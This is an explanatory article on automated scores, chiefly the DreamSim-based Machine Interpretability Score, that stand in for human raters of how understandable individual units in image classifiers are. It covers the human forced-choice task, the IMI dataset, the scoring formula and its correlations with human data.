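# Automated Scores That Stand In for Human Raters of Image-Model Units

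## What do human raters measure, and why replace them?

Image models are neural networks that take a picture as input and return information about it, such as the name of the object it shows. They learn to do this through training, which sets millions of numerical weights that people cannot easily interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain how such networks work internally, often one small part at a time. To test whether people can understand a part, researchers show raters some images that activate it strongly and some that activate it weakly, then ask which of two new images activates it more. Collecting the answers takes time and money, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the raters with a program that estimates how similar two images look, and calls the resulting score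 the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

### Units and the images that explain them

A unit is one measured element of the network, and it outputs a single number, its activation, for any given image. The simplest unit is a neuron. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of the image, so each filter produces a map of values, called a channel. Researchers usually average this map and treat the mean as the activation of one unit. A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s that much of this research uses, has roughly 7,000 units.

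One way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, usually ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and sort them by the activation they produce. The photographs with the highest and lowest activations are the unit's natural exemplars. This method takes little effort, but features often appear together in photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one the unit responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

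Feature visualization is meant to get around this with a synthetic image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image in the direction that raises the unit's activation. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable. They therefore shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps, which suppresses patterns that work only at one exact position. They can also produce several images at once and penalize similarity between them. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single synthetic image with eyes and downward curves suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set suggested that the unit detects fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

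The same article shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a common explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, propose that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions in activation space, and that the overlap does little harm as long as few of the features occur in any one image. A single neuron then responds to several features. Such a unit is hard for a person to rate because the images that activate it most may have no subject in common.

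### One trial of the forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) to test whether feature visualizations help people at all. In its standard form, the rater sees nine positive explanation images, which activate the unit strongly, on one side of the screen and nine negative ones, which activate it weakly, on the other. Between them are two query images, photographs the rater has not seen before, one of which activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. Raters pick the one they think belongs with the positive images by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which also records their confidence, and then learn the right answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

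Suppose the positive images all contain stripes and the negative ones all show open sky, while the queries are a zebra and an empty beach. A rater may choose the zebra because it has stripes, or by elimination because the beach goes with the skies. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) count choosing by elimination as a flaw in the task. Neither approach requires knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the positive images were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query would be another favorite.

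The first experiment tested ten people on GoogLeNet units. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars, in 82% with feature visualizations, and at close to chance with no explanation images. The photographs had been included only as a baseline, so their lead was a surprise, and it is why the MIS work relies mainly on natural exemplars. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between specialists and lay participants. Accuracy in that experiment depended heavily on the display, rising from 73% with one positive photograph as the only explanation to 91% with nine positive and nine negative ones.

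These figures are high partly because Borowski and colleagues wanted the best performance people could reach, so they drew the query images from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Accuracy drops sharply when the queries are less extreme. They also admit that raters often found the right image in trials where they themselves could not see how.

A unit's human interpretability score (HIS) is the share of correct choices raters make for it. It measures whether people can match new extreme images to old ones, without having to name what the unit responds to or say where in the image that appears. The score also depends on the kind of explanation, so the same unit can score well with photographs and badly with synthetic images.

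### The IMI dataset

The early experiments took place in a darkened room with a chinrest, which limited how many people could take part. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, moved the work to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and confirmed that photographs still beat feature visualizations there. In the main experiment, raters saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different spot, and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with explanation images and 60% without, a much smaller gain than in the original task.

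Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the online method to run the forced-choice task on nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the others were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million, and one was trained to be harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. For the main comparison, they drew 84 units per model by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because a plain random draw would have favored the later layers, which tend to have more units. They tested all nine models with natural exemplars and seven with feature visualizations as well. They left the two vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, out of the feature visualization trials because no generally accepted visualization method existed for them.

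A single pair of query images could make a unit look easier or harder than it is, so each unit appeared in several trials with different images. The experimenters reserved a unit's most extreme photographs as explanation images and used the next most extreme as queries. They then sorted the explanation images into nine bands by activation and gave every trial one image from each band, so that no trial had a stronger set than another.

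Each worker did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones mixed with five "catch" trials whose answer was obvious. Recruitment continued until 63 workers per model and type of explanation had passed the quality checks, which gives 30 answers for each of the 84 units. Workers failed the checks if they missed more than one catch trial, read the instructions in under 15 seconds, finished everything in under 135 seconds, or chose the query in the same position more than 90% of the time. About 76,000 of the 133,310 responses passed, and the experimenters paid for the rest as well.

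A score from thirty answers is still a rough estimate. If raters have a true 80% chance of getting a unit right, the standard deviation of the measured score is about seven percentage points, so units that score 75% and 85% may have the same true rate. This sampling error also limits how closely any prediction can match the human scores.

On average, raters chose correctly in about 80% of trials with natural exemplars, whichever model the units came from. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, but units within a single model differed widely. The experimenters tried to predict which units would be easy from how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit activates. Neither measure had a meaningful relation to the human scores.

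The results are public as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), a dataset covering 767 units in the nine models. Each response consists of the rater's choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time, and the dataset also includes the query and explanation images. *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the public record, has the responses that passed the checks in one file and the rest, meant for development and debugging, in another. The stated purpose was to let others build automated measures. IMI provides the human scores that such a measure should predict but does not specify what to predict them from.

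### What the answers cost

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel paid workers $2.79 per task, aiming for a wage of $15 an hour, and spent around $12,000 including the platform's fees. They estimated that covering every unit of GoogLeNet, a small network by current standards, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later used the MIS to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. They estimated that doing the same with people would cost over $1 billion.

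The billion-dollar figure is rough. At the GoogLeNet estimate of roughly $3.60 a unit, 70 million units would cost about $250 million. A billion dollars matches the 2023 study's overall spending of about $16 a unit, but that money also paid for trials with synthetic images and harder versions of the task. Either amount is far more than an interpretability group could spend.

Human raters are still affordable when researchers only want to compare whole models. Colin and colleagues recently tested around 6,000 units from six models by paying about 440 people $2.95 each, or some $1,300 before fees. They could do so because a pilot had shown that a stable average for a model depends more on the number of units than on repeated answers for each. In one of their two tasks, people clicked on the spot in an image that they thought activated the unit. Each unit received fewer than two clicks on average,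 which is enough to rank six models but far too few to score a particular unit. The case for automation is therefore strongest where researchers need a score for every unit, for instance to find the least understandable ones in a network or to follow units through training.

### What to ask of a proxy

A proxy here is a score that a program computes to stand in for the HIS. The MIS, for example, runs the same explanation and query images through an image-similarity model and estimates the probability of a correct choice.

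A proxy can match human raters more easily on a model's average score than on single units, because averaging over many units shrinks the errors in both the human and the machine scores. A proxy could therefore rank the nine IMI models correctly and still score their individual units inaccurately.

If a proxy consistently overrates one kind of unit, any network with many such units will look more understandable than it is, and scoring more units will not correct the mistake. Random errors matter little when comparing large networks.

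Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that automated scores will help researchers build more interpretable networks, because "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". They also warn that optimizing such a score could produce models that score very well but whose workings remain obscure to people. IMI can't be used to test whether this happens, because none of its nine models had been trained to raise such a score.

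## How does an image-similarity model do the rater's job?

To replace human raters, a program needs a measurable property of a unit that predicts how often people choose correctly. Researchers first looked for one in the unit's activations and found nothing useful. They made more progress by comparing the images.

### Attempts before the MIS

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had tested whether concentrated or rare activations predict the human scores in IMI. Concentration might predict the scores because people notice a feature more easily when it sits at one spot in the image. They measured it as local contrast, which is how much the values in a unit's activation map differ from those nearby, averaged over ImageNet's validation photographs. They compared local contrast with the human scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when two rankings are unrelated.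 The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, depending on the network.

Two measures of how rarely a unit activates did not predict the human scores, even though a unit that seldom activates probably responds to something specific. The first was the share of positions in the activation map with no positive value, and the second was the share of photographs in which the whole map has none. All of these measures describe where and how often a unit activates, but not what the photographs show. Raters see only the photographs, so a program that imitates them probably needs the photographs as input too.

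In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human rater with LPIPS, a perceptual similarity model that estimates how alike two images look to people. LPIPS runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, measures the distance between their feature maps at several layers, and combines the distances using learned weights. The paper's program compares each query image with the nine positive explanation images and keeps only the highest similarity. It then picks the query with the higher value. It does not use the negative explanation images.

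They tested the program on IMI's human responses for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The program's choices matched the raters' best in the early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, so the program was far from perfect even in those layers. It also often chose correctly in nearly every task, so its accuracy barely distinguished one unit from another.

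Klindt and colleagues therefore preferred what they call an interpretability index, the average similarity between a unit's five most activating images. It needs no query images and takes less computation. They used it to ask whether some directions in activation space are easier to understand than single neurons. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they clustered the activations and used the clusters to define directions. These directions had a higher average index than both the neurons and the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. IMI has no human scores for such directions, so the evidence for their advantage comes from automated measures and looking at example images.

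The weaker results in later layers may be due to LPIPS comparing images in small patches of 64 by 64 pixels. This works better for edges and textures, which early layers tend to detect, than for whole objects. Klindt later started the MIS project with Zimmermann and Brendel, and they replaced LPIPS with a newer similarity model, DreamSim.

### How DreamSim measures similarity

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a similarity model that considers the whole image, including its layout, objects and poses. To collect training data, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of one category at a time. Slightly more than half of the categories came from ImageNet. They arranged the pictures into 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations from the same prompt, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which variation looked more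 like the reference. Over ten rounds, they discarded every triplet on which workers disagreed, leaving 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes each.

A separate test examined whether these choices reflected immediate perception or conscious reasoning. People saw images for half a second each and said whether two of them were the same. Similarity models that predicted people's answers well in one test also tended to do so in the other, which suggests that the triplets capture something more general than answers to one type of question.

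DreamSim combines three existing networks. CLIP learned to match images with captions, OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, and DINO learned from images without labels. Each network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. DreamSim joins the three embeddings into one and compares two images by the cosine of the angle between their combined embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

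Fu and colleagues tuned the combined model on 80% of the triplets. They defined the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine and penalized the model unless the variation people had chosen was closer to the reference than the other by at least 0.05. Training therefore concentrated on triplets the model got wrong or only just right. They used LoRA, a method that adjusts a large network by training a small number of weights, here about 0.67% of each network's total. The tuned model agreed with people on 96.16% of triplets, compared with about 90% for DINO without tuning.

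The forced-choice task is harder than the test behind that figure, which used only the fifth of the original triplets on which everyone agreed. A rater has to match a photograph to nine others that may have only one detail in common, such as a texture or a curve. DreamSim estimates how alike two images are overall and cannot isolate that detail. Fu and colleagues also found that it depends more on the foreground than on the background, so it may be a worse guide to units that respond to backgrounds.

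DreamSim also learned from captions, as did two of the nine IMI models it helps to score, which are CLIP models. It might rate images that strongly activate a CLIP unit as similar partly because of this shared kind of training. Such units would then appear easier than people find them.

### Building the tasks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel build 20 forced-choice tasks for each unit. Each task uses nine explanation images and one query from each end of the unit's range, so the full set takes 20 × (9 + 1) = 200 photographs per end. As in the human experiments, the 180 most extreme photographs at each end serve as explanation images, the next 20 serve as queries, and each photograph appears in exactly one task.

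The 400 photographs are about 0.03% of ImageNet's training set, so the automated score, like the human one, covers only the extremes. The human scores in IMI come from half as many tasks, with three raters answering each of ten tasks per unit, for a total of 30 answers.

### From similarities to a score

In each task, the program first computes how similar each query is to each set of explanation images. Let q₊ be the query that activates the unit strongly and q₋ the one that activates it weakly, and let E₊ and E₋ be the positive and negative explanation images. The similarity of a query q to a set E is the average of its nine DreamSim similarities:

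s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over the images e in E

Here f is the cosine similarity from DreamSim. For each query, the program then subtracts its similarity to the negative set from its similarity to the positive set:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

The program is right if Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋, because the strongly activating query then leans further toward the positive images. The gap Δ₊ − Δ₋ is the margin. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts it into a probability of choosing correctly:

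p = σ(c × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, the same as guessing. The constant c determines how quickly the probability rises as the margin grows. A value of 6.25 fits the published scores, for reasons explained after the example. The MIS is the average of p over the 20 tasks.

Take the unit from the earlier example, whose positive images contain stripes and whose negative images show open sky. The queries are a zebra, which activates the unit strongly, and an empty beach. With three explanation images on each side instead of nine, and invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

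| Query | Similarity to striped images | Average | Similarity to sky images | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.62, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beach | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.17 |

The margin is 0.25 − (−0.17) = 0.42. Multiplying by 6.25 gives 2.625, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.93.

Suppose that in another task for the same unit, the strongly activating query is a striped sail against a blue sky. DreamSim might rate it about as similar to the sky photographs as to the striped ones, giving a margin of −0.04 and a probability of 0.44. Counting correct choices would give this unit one out of two, or 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.69, because the correct choice was clear and the wrong one was nearly a tie.

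The strongly activating query doesn't have to be closer to the positive images than to the negative ones. If Δ₊ were −0.02 and Δ₋ were −0.20, both queries would look more like the sky photographs, but the margin would still be 0.18 and the probability 0.75. Human raters likewise must choose one of the two images even if neither fits well.

The calculation also works with feature visualizations, but changing the explanation method can change the score, as it can with human raters. The workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), suggests using a unit's highest MIS across several explanation methods as its general score.

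### What averaging the similarities implies

Because the program averages cosine similarities, the whole calculation reduces to a comparison of averages. Scale every embedding to length 1 and write z(x) for the embedding of image x. The cosine similarity of two images is then the inner product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The average of a query's inner products with nine images equals its inner product with the average of the nine embeddings. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average embeddings, or centroids, of the positive and negative explanation images, then:

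Δ₊ = z(q₊) · μ₊ − z(q₊) · μ₋ = z(q₊) · (μ₊ − μ₋)

Δ₋ = z(q₋) · μ₊ − z(q₋) · μ₋ = z(q₋) · (μ₊ − μ₋)

Subtracting one from the other gives the margin:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = (z(q₊) − z(q₋)) · (μ₊ − μ₋)

The program draws a line from the average negative image to the average positive image in DreamSim's embedding space and picks whichever query lies further along it. This makes it a linear classifier that needs no training for a new unit, because the explanation images determine the line. The nine images on each side affect the result only through their average, so the program can't distinguish one group of similar images from several different groups with the same average.

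Rearranging the terms gives another way to read the margin:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q₊, E₊) + s(q₋, E₋)] − [s(q₊, E₋) + s(q₋, E₊)]

The first bracket adds each query's similarity to its own set, and the second adds each query's similarity to the opposite set. In the zebra example, the score is (0.50 + 0.45) − (0.25 + 0.28) = 0.42, as before. A unit scores well when its strongly activating images resemble each other, its weakly activating images resemble each other, and the two groups look different.

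The interpretability index of Klindt and colleagues covers only the strongly activating images. With cosine similarity, the index would measure how tightly those images cluster, because their average similarity, counting each image's similarity to itself, equals the squared length of the centroid of their normalized embeddings. The MIS also accounts for the weakly activating images and the distance between the two groups.

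Most of the margin can even come from the weakly activating images, much as a human rater can choose by elimination. Suppose a unit's strongly activating images have so little in common that a new one has an average similarity of only 0.2 to them. If its weakly activating images all show sky and have an average similarity of 0.6, and images from opposite groups have a similarity of 0.2, the margin is (0.2 + 0.6) − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4, and the probability of a correct choice is 0.92.

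### The constant that sets the scale

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set the constant in the sigmoid, α, to 0.16. They chose this value by matching the range of the MIS to that of the human scores on a random 5% of the IMI units (about 38). Because α is the only number they fitted, they see little risk that the MIS works well on IMI merely because they adjusted it to those data. They also compared three similarity models on IMI and recommended the one that did best, but a choice among three options leaves little room for overfitting.

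However, the formula as printed can't produce the scores in the paper. It multiplies the margin by α, which is 0.16. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ and Δ₋ lie between −2 and 2 and the margin can't exceed 4. The highest possible score is therefore the sigmoid of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, which is about 0.65. But the 42 highest-scoring GoogLeNet units that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel selected for a follow-up experiment average 0.99, and the 42 lowest-scoring ones average 0.63. Across the 835 models in their survey, the lowest model averages are about 0.80. The multiplier would have to be at least 1.15 for a unit to score 0.99.

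Dividing by 0.16 instead removes the contradiction. A score of 0.99 then requires a typical margin of about 0.74, which is well within the possible range, and a score of 0.63 requires about 0.09. In the zebra example, dividing by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.93, while multiplying by 0.16 gives 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Most likely, α is a divisor and the printed formula has a notation error. The workshop version and an early preprint with the same title also print α as a multiplier, so the error would have carried over between versions. The project page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes the classifier only as "hard-coded" and gives no formula, so division by α is an inference from the published scores. The similarities may instead have been on a larger scale before they entered the formula, which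 would have the same effect. Only the code behind the scores could settle which explanation is right. Anyone who rebuilds the MIS from the paper should refit the constant on IMI units instead of copying the printed formula.

The constant c affects how the results of the 20 tasks combine, but not which query the program picks, since that depends only on whether the margin is positive. If c is very small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line and the MIS ranks units by their average margin. If c is very large, every probability is close to 0 or 1 and the MIS becomes the share of correct choices, which Klindt and colleagues found was too often at its maximum. With c at 6.25, the MIS falls between these two measures, so it can still separate units for which the program chooses correctly every time.

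This can change the order of two units. Suppose one unit has a margin of 0.2 in every task, while another has 0.6 in half of its tasks and −0.1 in the rest. The second unit has the higher average margin, 0.25 against 0.2. With c at 6.25, however, the steady unit scores 0.78 and the uneven one 0.66, because a large margin can't raise a probability above 1 to make up for the failures. With the printed multiplier of 0.16, the uneven unit would score slightly higher.

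### How many tasks are enough

The program always returns the same answer for the same images, so the MIS has none of the noise that comes from asking a limited number of people. The score still depends on which photographs appear together in a task. If a unit's probabilities vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 20 tasks has a standard error of about 0.045.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used 20 tasks per unit because earlier human experiments had used up to 20. They then tested on GoogLeNet how much the score changes with fewer tasks. In one version, they built 20 tasks and scored only the first few, adding one at a time. In the other, they rebuilt every task whenever they changed the number of tasks, which is closer to practice because that number determines which photographs each task contains. In both versions, the score moved steadily closer to the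 20-task result as they added tasks, though more slowly when they rebuilt them.

This test can't fully establish that 20 tasks are enough. It compares against the 20-task score, so the difference has to reach zero once all 20 tasks are used. Comparing against 40 or 100 tasks would be more informative, but it would also change what the score measures. A hundred tasks need the 1,000 most activating photographs instead of the top 200, so they include less extreme images.

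### Units that never change

Some units give practically the same output for every image. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel leave out any unit whose highest and lowest activations across ImageNet's training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸, because it has no behavior to understand. Of the 835 models, 256 have no such units. In 89 models they make up more than 1% of all units, and in 22 of those more than 5%.

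Leaving out constant units slightly raises the averages of the models that have them. The "most activating" photographs of a constant unit would be arbitrary, so its score should be close to 0.5. In a model where 5% of units are constant and the rest average 0.85, including the constant units would lower the average to about 0.83. That difference is noticeable because model averages range only from about 0.80 to 0.91, but it affects few models.

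### Computing the score for millions of units

Scoring a unit takes 20 tasks, each comparing two query images with 18 explanation images. That makes 720 similarities per unit, or about 50 billion for 70 million units. Running DreamSim afresh for each pair would be far too slow. Because the pairs all come from the same 1.28 million photographs, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compute each photograph's DreamSim embedding once and store it. Each similarity is then the cosine between two stored embeddings.

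Most of the remaining work is running the photographs through the network under study. A single pass over the dataset records the activations of all the network's units, which supplies both the explanation images and the queries. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti or V100 graphics processor, processing a model took less than an hour on average, or roughly a twentieth of a second per unit across the whole survey.

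Feature visualizations take far more computation than natural exemplars, because each one requires hundreds of passes through the network. For the IMI experiments, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used 25 GPUs for about 12 hours to produce visualizations for 100 units of a typical model, or about three GPU-hours per unit. At that rate, 70 million units would take more than 200 million GPU-hours, so scoring on this scale is practical only with natural exemplars.

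## How closely do the scores match human data?

The MIS correlates with the human scores in IMI at 0.80 across single units and 0.98 across averages for whole models. The single-unit correlation is a better measure of how well the score works, because a much cruder similarity model also reaches 0.98 on averages.

Both figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation considers only the rankings.

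### Averages over whole models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel averaged the MIS and the HIS over each model's units and compared the 14 pairs of averages. The Pearson correlation was 0.98 and the Spearman correlation was 0.94. They regard this result as strong evidence for the MIS because they built it without using any information about the models' ranking.

There are 14 pairs for nine models because people rated two of the models in several settings. The two models are almost certainly ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version, for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment with harder queries. They took queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations instead of using the most extreme photographs, and accuracy fell steeply.

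The harder settings matter because the nine models barely differ in the standard task, where people score about 80% on all of them. Human averages in the plot of the 14 pairs range from about 0.6 to 0.9, and most of that spread probably comes from the difficulty of the queries. A few low points can produce a high Pearson correlation by themselves. Suppose nine conditions average 0.80 on both scores and five harder ones average 0.65. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each group, and each has a standard deviation of 0.02 there, Pearson's correlation is 0.93. That correlation would show only that the program's scores also drop on harder tasks.

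Spearman's correlation is more informative here. It would be only 0.69 in the same example, so the reported 0.94 requires some agreement within the groups. If the five harder conditions rank below the nine standard ones on both scores, an overall correlation of 0.94 implies a rank correlation of at least 0.77 among the nine models.

The correlation is respectable, given that most differences between the nine models' human averages are not statistically significant. But a model's MIS and human averages presumably cover the same 84 or so units, so a sample of unusually easy units would raise both. The correlation therefore shows that the MIS can reproduce the human average for a given set of units, but not that those units represent the whole model.

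### Single units

Across the 767 individual units in IMI, the MIS and the human scores have Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.82. Local contrast had a much weaker correlation with the human scores. The MIS accounts for 64% of the variance in the measured human scores. Part of the remaining 36% is sampling error in those scores, which no program could predict.

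Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel repeated the comparison with two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS. LPIPS here uses features from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. DISTS compares structure and texture using features from VGG16, another early classifier. An early preprint of the work, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds a third comparison. It sorts the units by MIS into 20 bins of about 38 units each and uses only each bin's average human score.

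| Similarity model | Single units (Pearson / Spearman) | 14 model averages (Pearson / Spearman) | 20 bins of units (Pearson / Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| DISTS | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

(A second plot in the same appendix swaps the two unit-level values for LPIPS.)

The three models differ widely on single units. LPIPS explains only about a quarter of the variance, compared with 64% for DreamSim. On model averages, all three perform about equally well, with DISTS slightly ahead. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose DreamSim because of the unit-level results. They do not mention refitting the constant α for the other two models. If they did not refit it, that might explain a small part of the gap on single units.

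### Why averages hide the errors

A rough calculation shows how far averaging shrinks a proxy's errors. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across units, and a proxy has a unit-level correlation of 0.5 with them. The best prediction from that proxy then misses a unit's human score by about 0.13. Over 84 units, independent errors of that size shrink to 0.13 / √84, or about 0.014. If the averages of the 14 conditions have a standard deviation of 0.07, the correlation between predicted and actual averages is

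√(0.07² / (0.07² + 0.014²)) ≈ 0.98

which is what LPIPS achieved. A proxy with a unit-level correlation of 0.8 would reach 0.99 in the same calculation. The two proxies are hard to tell apart with 14 points, although one explains more than twice as much of the variation between units.

The harder conditions also raise the correlations in this calculation. With only the nine standard conditions, and a standard deviation of 0.02 across their averages, the correlation would be about 0.82 for the weaker proxy and 0.90 for the better one. These spreads are illustrative, but whatever their exact size, a high correlation between model averages is easy to reach when the conditions differ a lot and each average covers many units.

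The binned plot has the same weakness. It is a reasonable way to see whether human scores rise steadily with the MIS, but a correlation of 0.99 across bins gives little indication of how well the MIS predicts the human score of an individual unit. Anyone proposing a new proxy should report its correlation across single units, preferably within each model.

### One correlation for nine models

The 0.80 correlation pools units from all nine models. Pooling can inflate a correlation, because a proxy that distinguishes easy models from hard ones can correlate with human data across the pool even if it can't rank the units within any one model. A researcher looking for the least understandable units in one network needs the correlation within that network.

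In the standard task, pooling probably makes little difference. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for model averages and 0.15 for units, differences between models account for less than 2% of the total variance. The effect would be larger if the pooled data included the harder versions of the task. Assuming a spread of 0.07 between conditions, as before, and 0.15 within them, a pooled correlation of 0.80 would correspond to about 0.76 within a condition.

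The MIS could work poorly for one of the models even though the average within-model correlation is near 0.8. IMI is too small to check this precisely. For 84 units and a measured correlation of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87. The nine models are also not a broad sample, since only two are vision transformers.

### Synthetic explanation images

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also computed the MIS with feature visualizations as explanation images, using the same settings as for photographs. Pearson's correlation with the human averages was 0.95 and Spearman's was 0.88. The score's success without retuning is encouraging because DreamSim had to compare photographs with synthetic images unlike those it was trained on.

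The comparison covers only model averages, though, and leaves out the two vision transformers. A proxy that predicts which units people understand from photographs may also fail to predict which ones they understand from synthetic images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found a clear correlation across units between people's scores on photographs and on synthetic images for some models, but none for others.

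### Predicting the scores of new units

All of these comparisons use human answers that already existed when the MIS was designed. For a stricter test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed the MIS for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that IMI does not cover. In each model they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and only then asked people to rate them. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models, while the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50.

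They recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the same task, pay and kind of quality checks as in IMI. With 30 answers per unit and 40 trials per person, 168 units would need only 126 people, so the 236 probably include some who failed the checks.

People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on the randomly chosen IMI units. The differences were statistically significant in both models. Across the newly rated units, Pearson's correlation between the MIS and the HIS was 0.85 and Spearman's was 0.81. The earlier workshop paper by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compares only the group averages, and the later version adds the correlations.

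Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel selected existing units by their score and did not change them, so the experiment is better described as a prediction made in advance than as a causal intervention, which is what they call it. It is still the most convincing of their tests, because nobody could have adjusted the score to fit answers that did not yet exist. It also resembles a real use of the MIS, which is to search thousands of units for those that people would find hardest.

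Leaving out the middle of a range of scores raises the correlation even when the prediction errors stay the same size, because the remaining scores are more spread out. The correlation of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the MIS predicted these units better than the ones in IMI.

Choosing units with extreme MIS values could raise a correlation of 0.80 to about 0.86. In IMI, a correlation of 0.80 means that the MIS explains 0.64 of the variance and leaves 0.36 unexplained, a ratio of 1.78. Two equal groups centered on 0.99 and about 0.61 have a standard deviation of at least 0.19. If the MIS has a standard deviation of 0.15 among random units, choosing the extremes multiplies its variance by about 1.6. This raises the ratio to 2.85 and the correlation to √(2.85 / 3.85) ≈ 0.86.

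The observed 0.85 is almost exactly the value expected if the MIS worked as well on new units as on old ones. The estimate assumes equal scatter at every score, which is not quite true because human scores near 100% vary less.

The Spearman correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that the MIS can rank units well within the easy group or within the hard group. The correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each group were random, as long as every easy unit had a higher human score than every hard unit. Most units lie in the middle of the range, and the evidence for those still comes from IMI.

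### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect proxy would not reach a correlation of 1, because the human scores contain sampling error. If raters have a true probability p of choosing correctly for a unit, the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers is

√(p × (1 − p) / 30)

With 30 answers, the standard deviation of the proportion correct is 0.073 when the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.8. It rises to 0.091 when people are guessing (p = 0.5) and falls to 0.040 when p is 0.95. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose 30 answers because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of 0.1.

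The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach given this error. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate it at 0.82. Since the MIS reaches 0.80, they describe its performance as almost perfect and warn that detecting further improvement might require more human answers.

The ceiling depends on how much units really differ. The variance of the measured scores is the variance of the true scores plus the average sampling variance. A predictor that knew every true score would have an expected correlation with the measured scores of

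√(true variance / measured variance)

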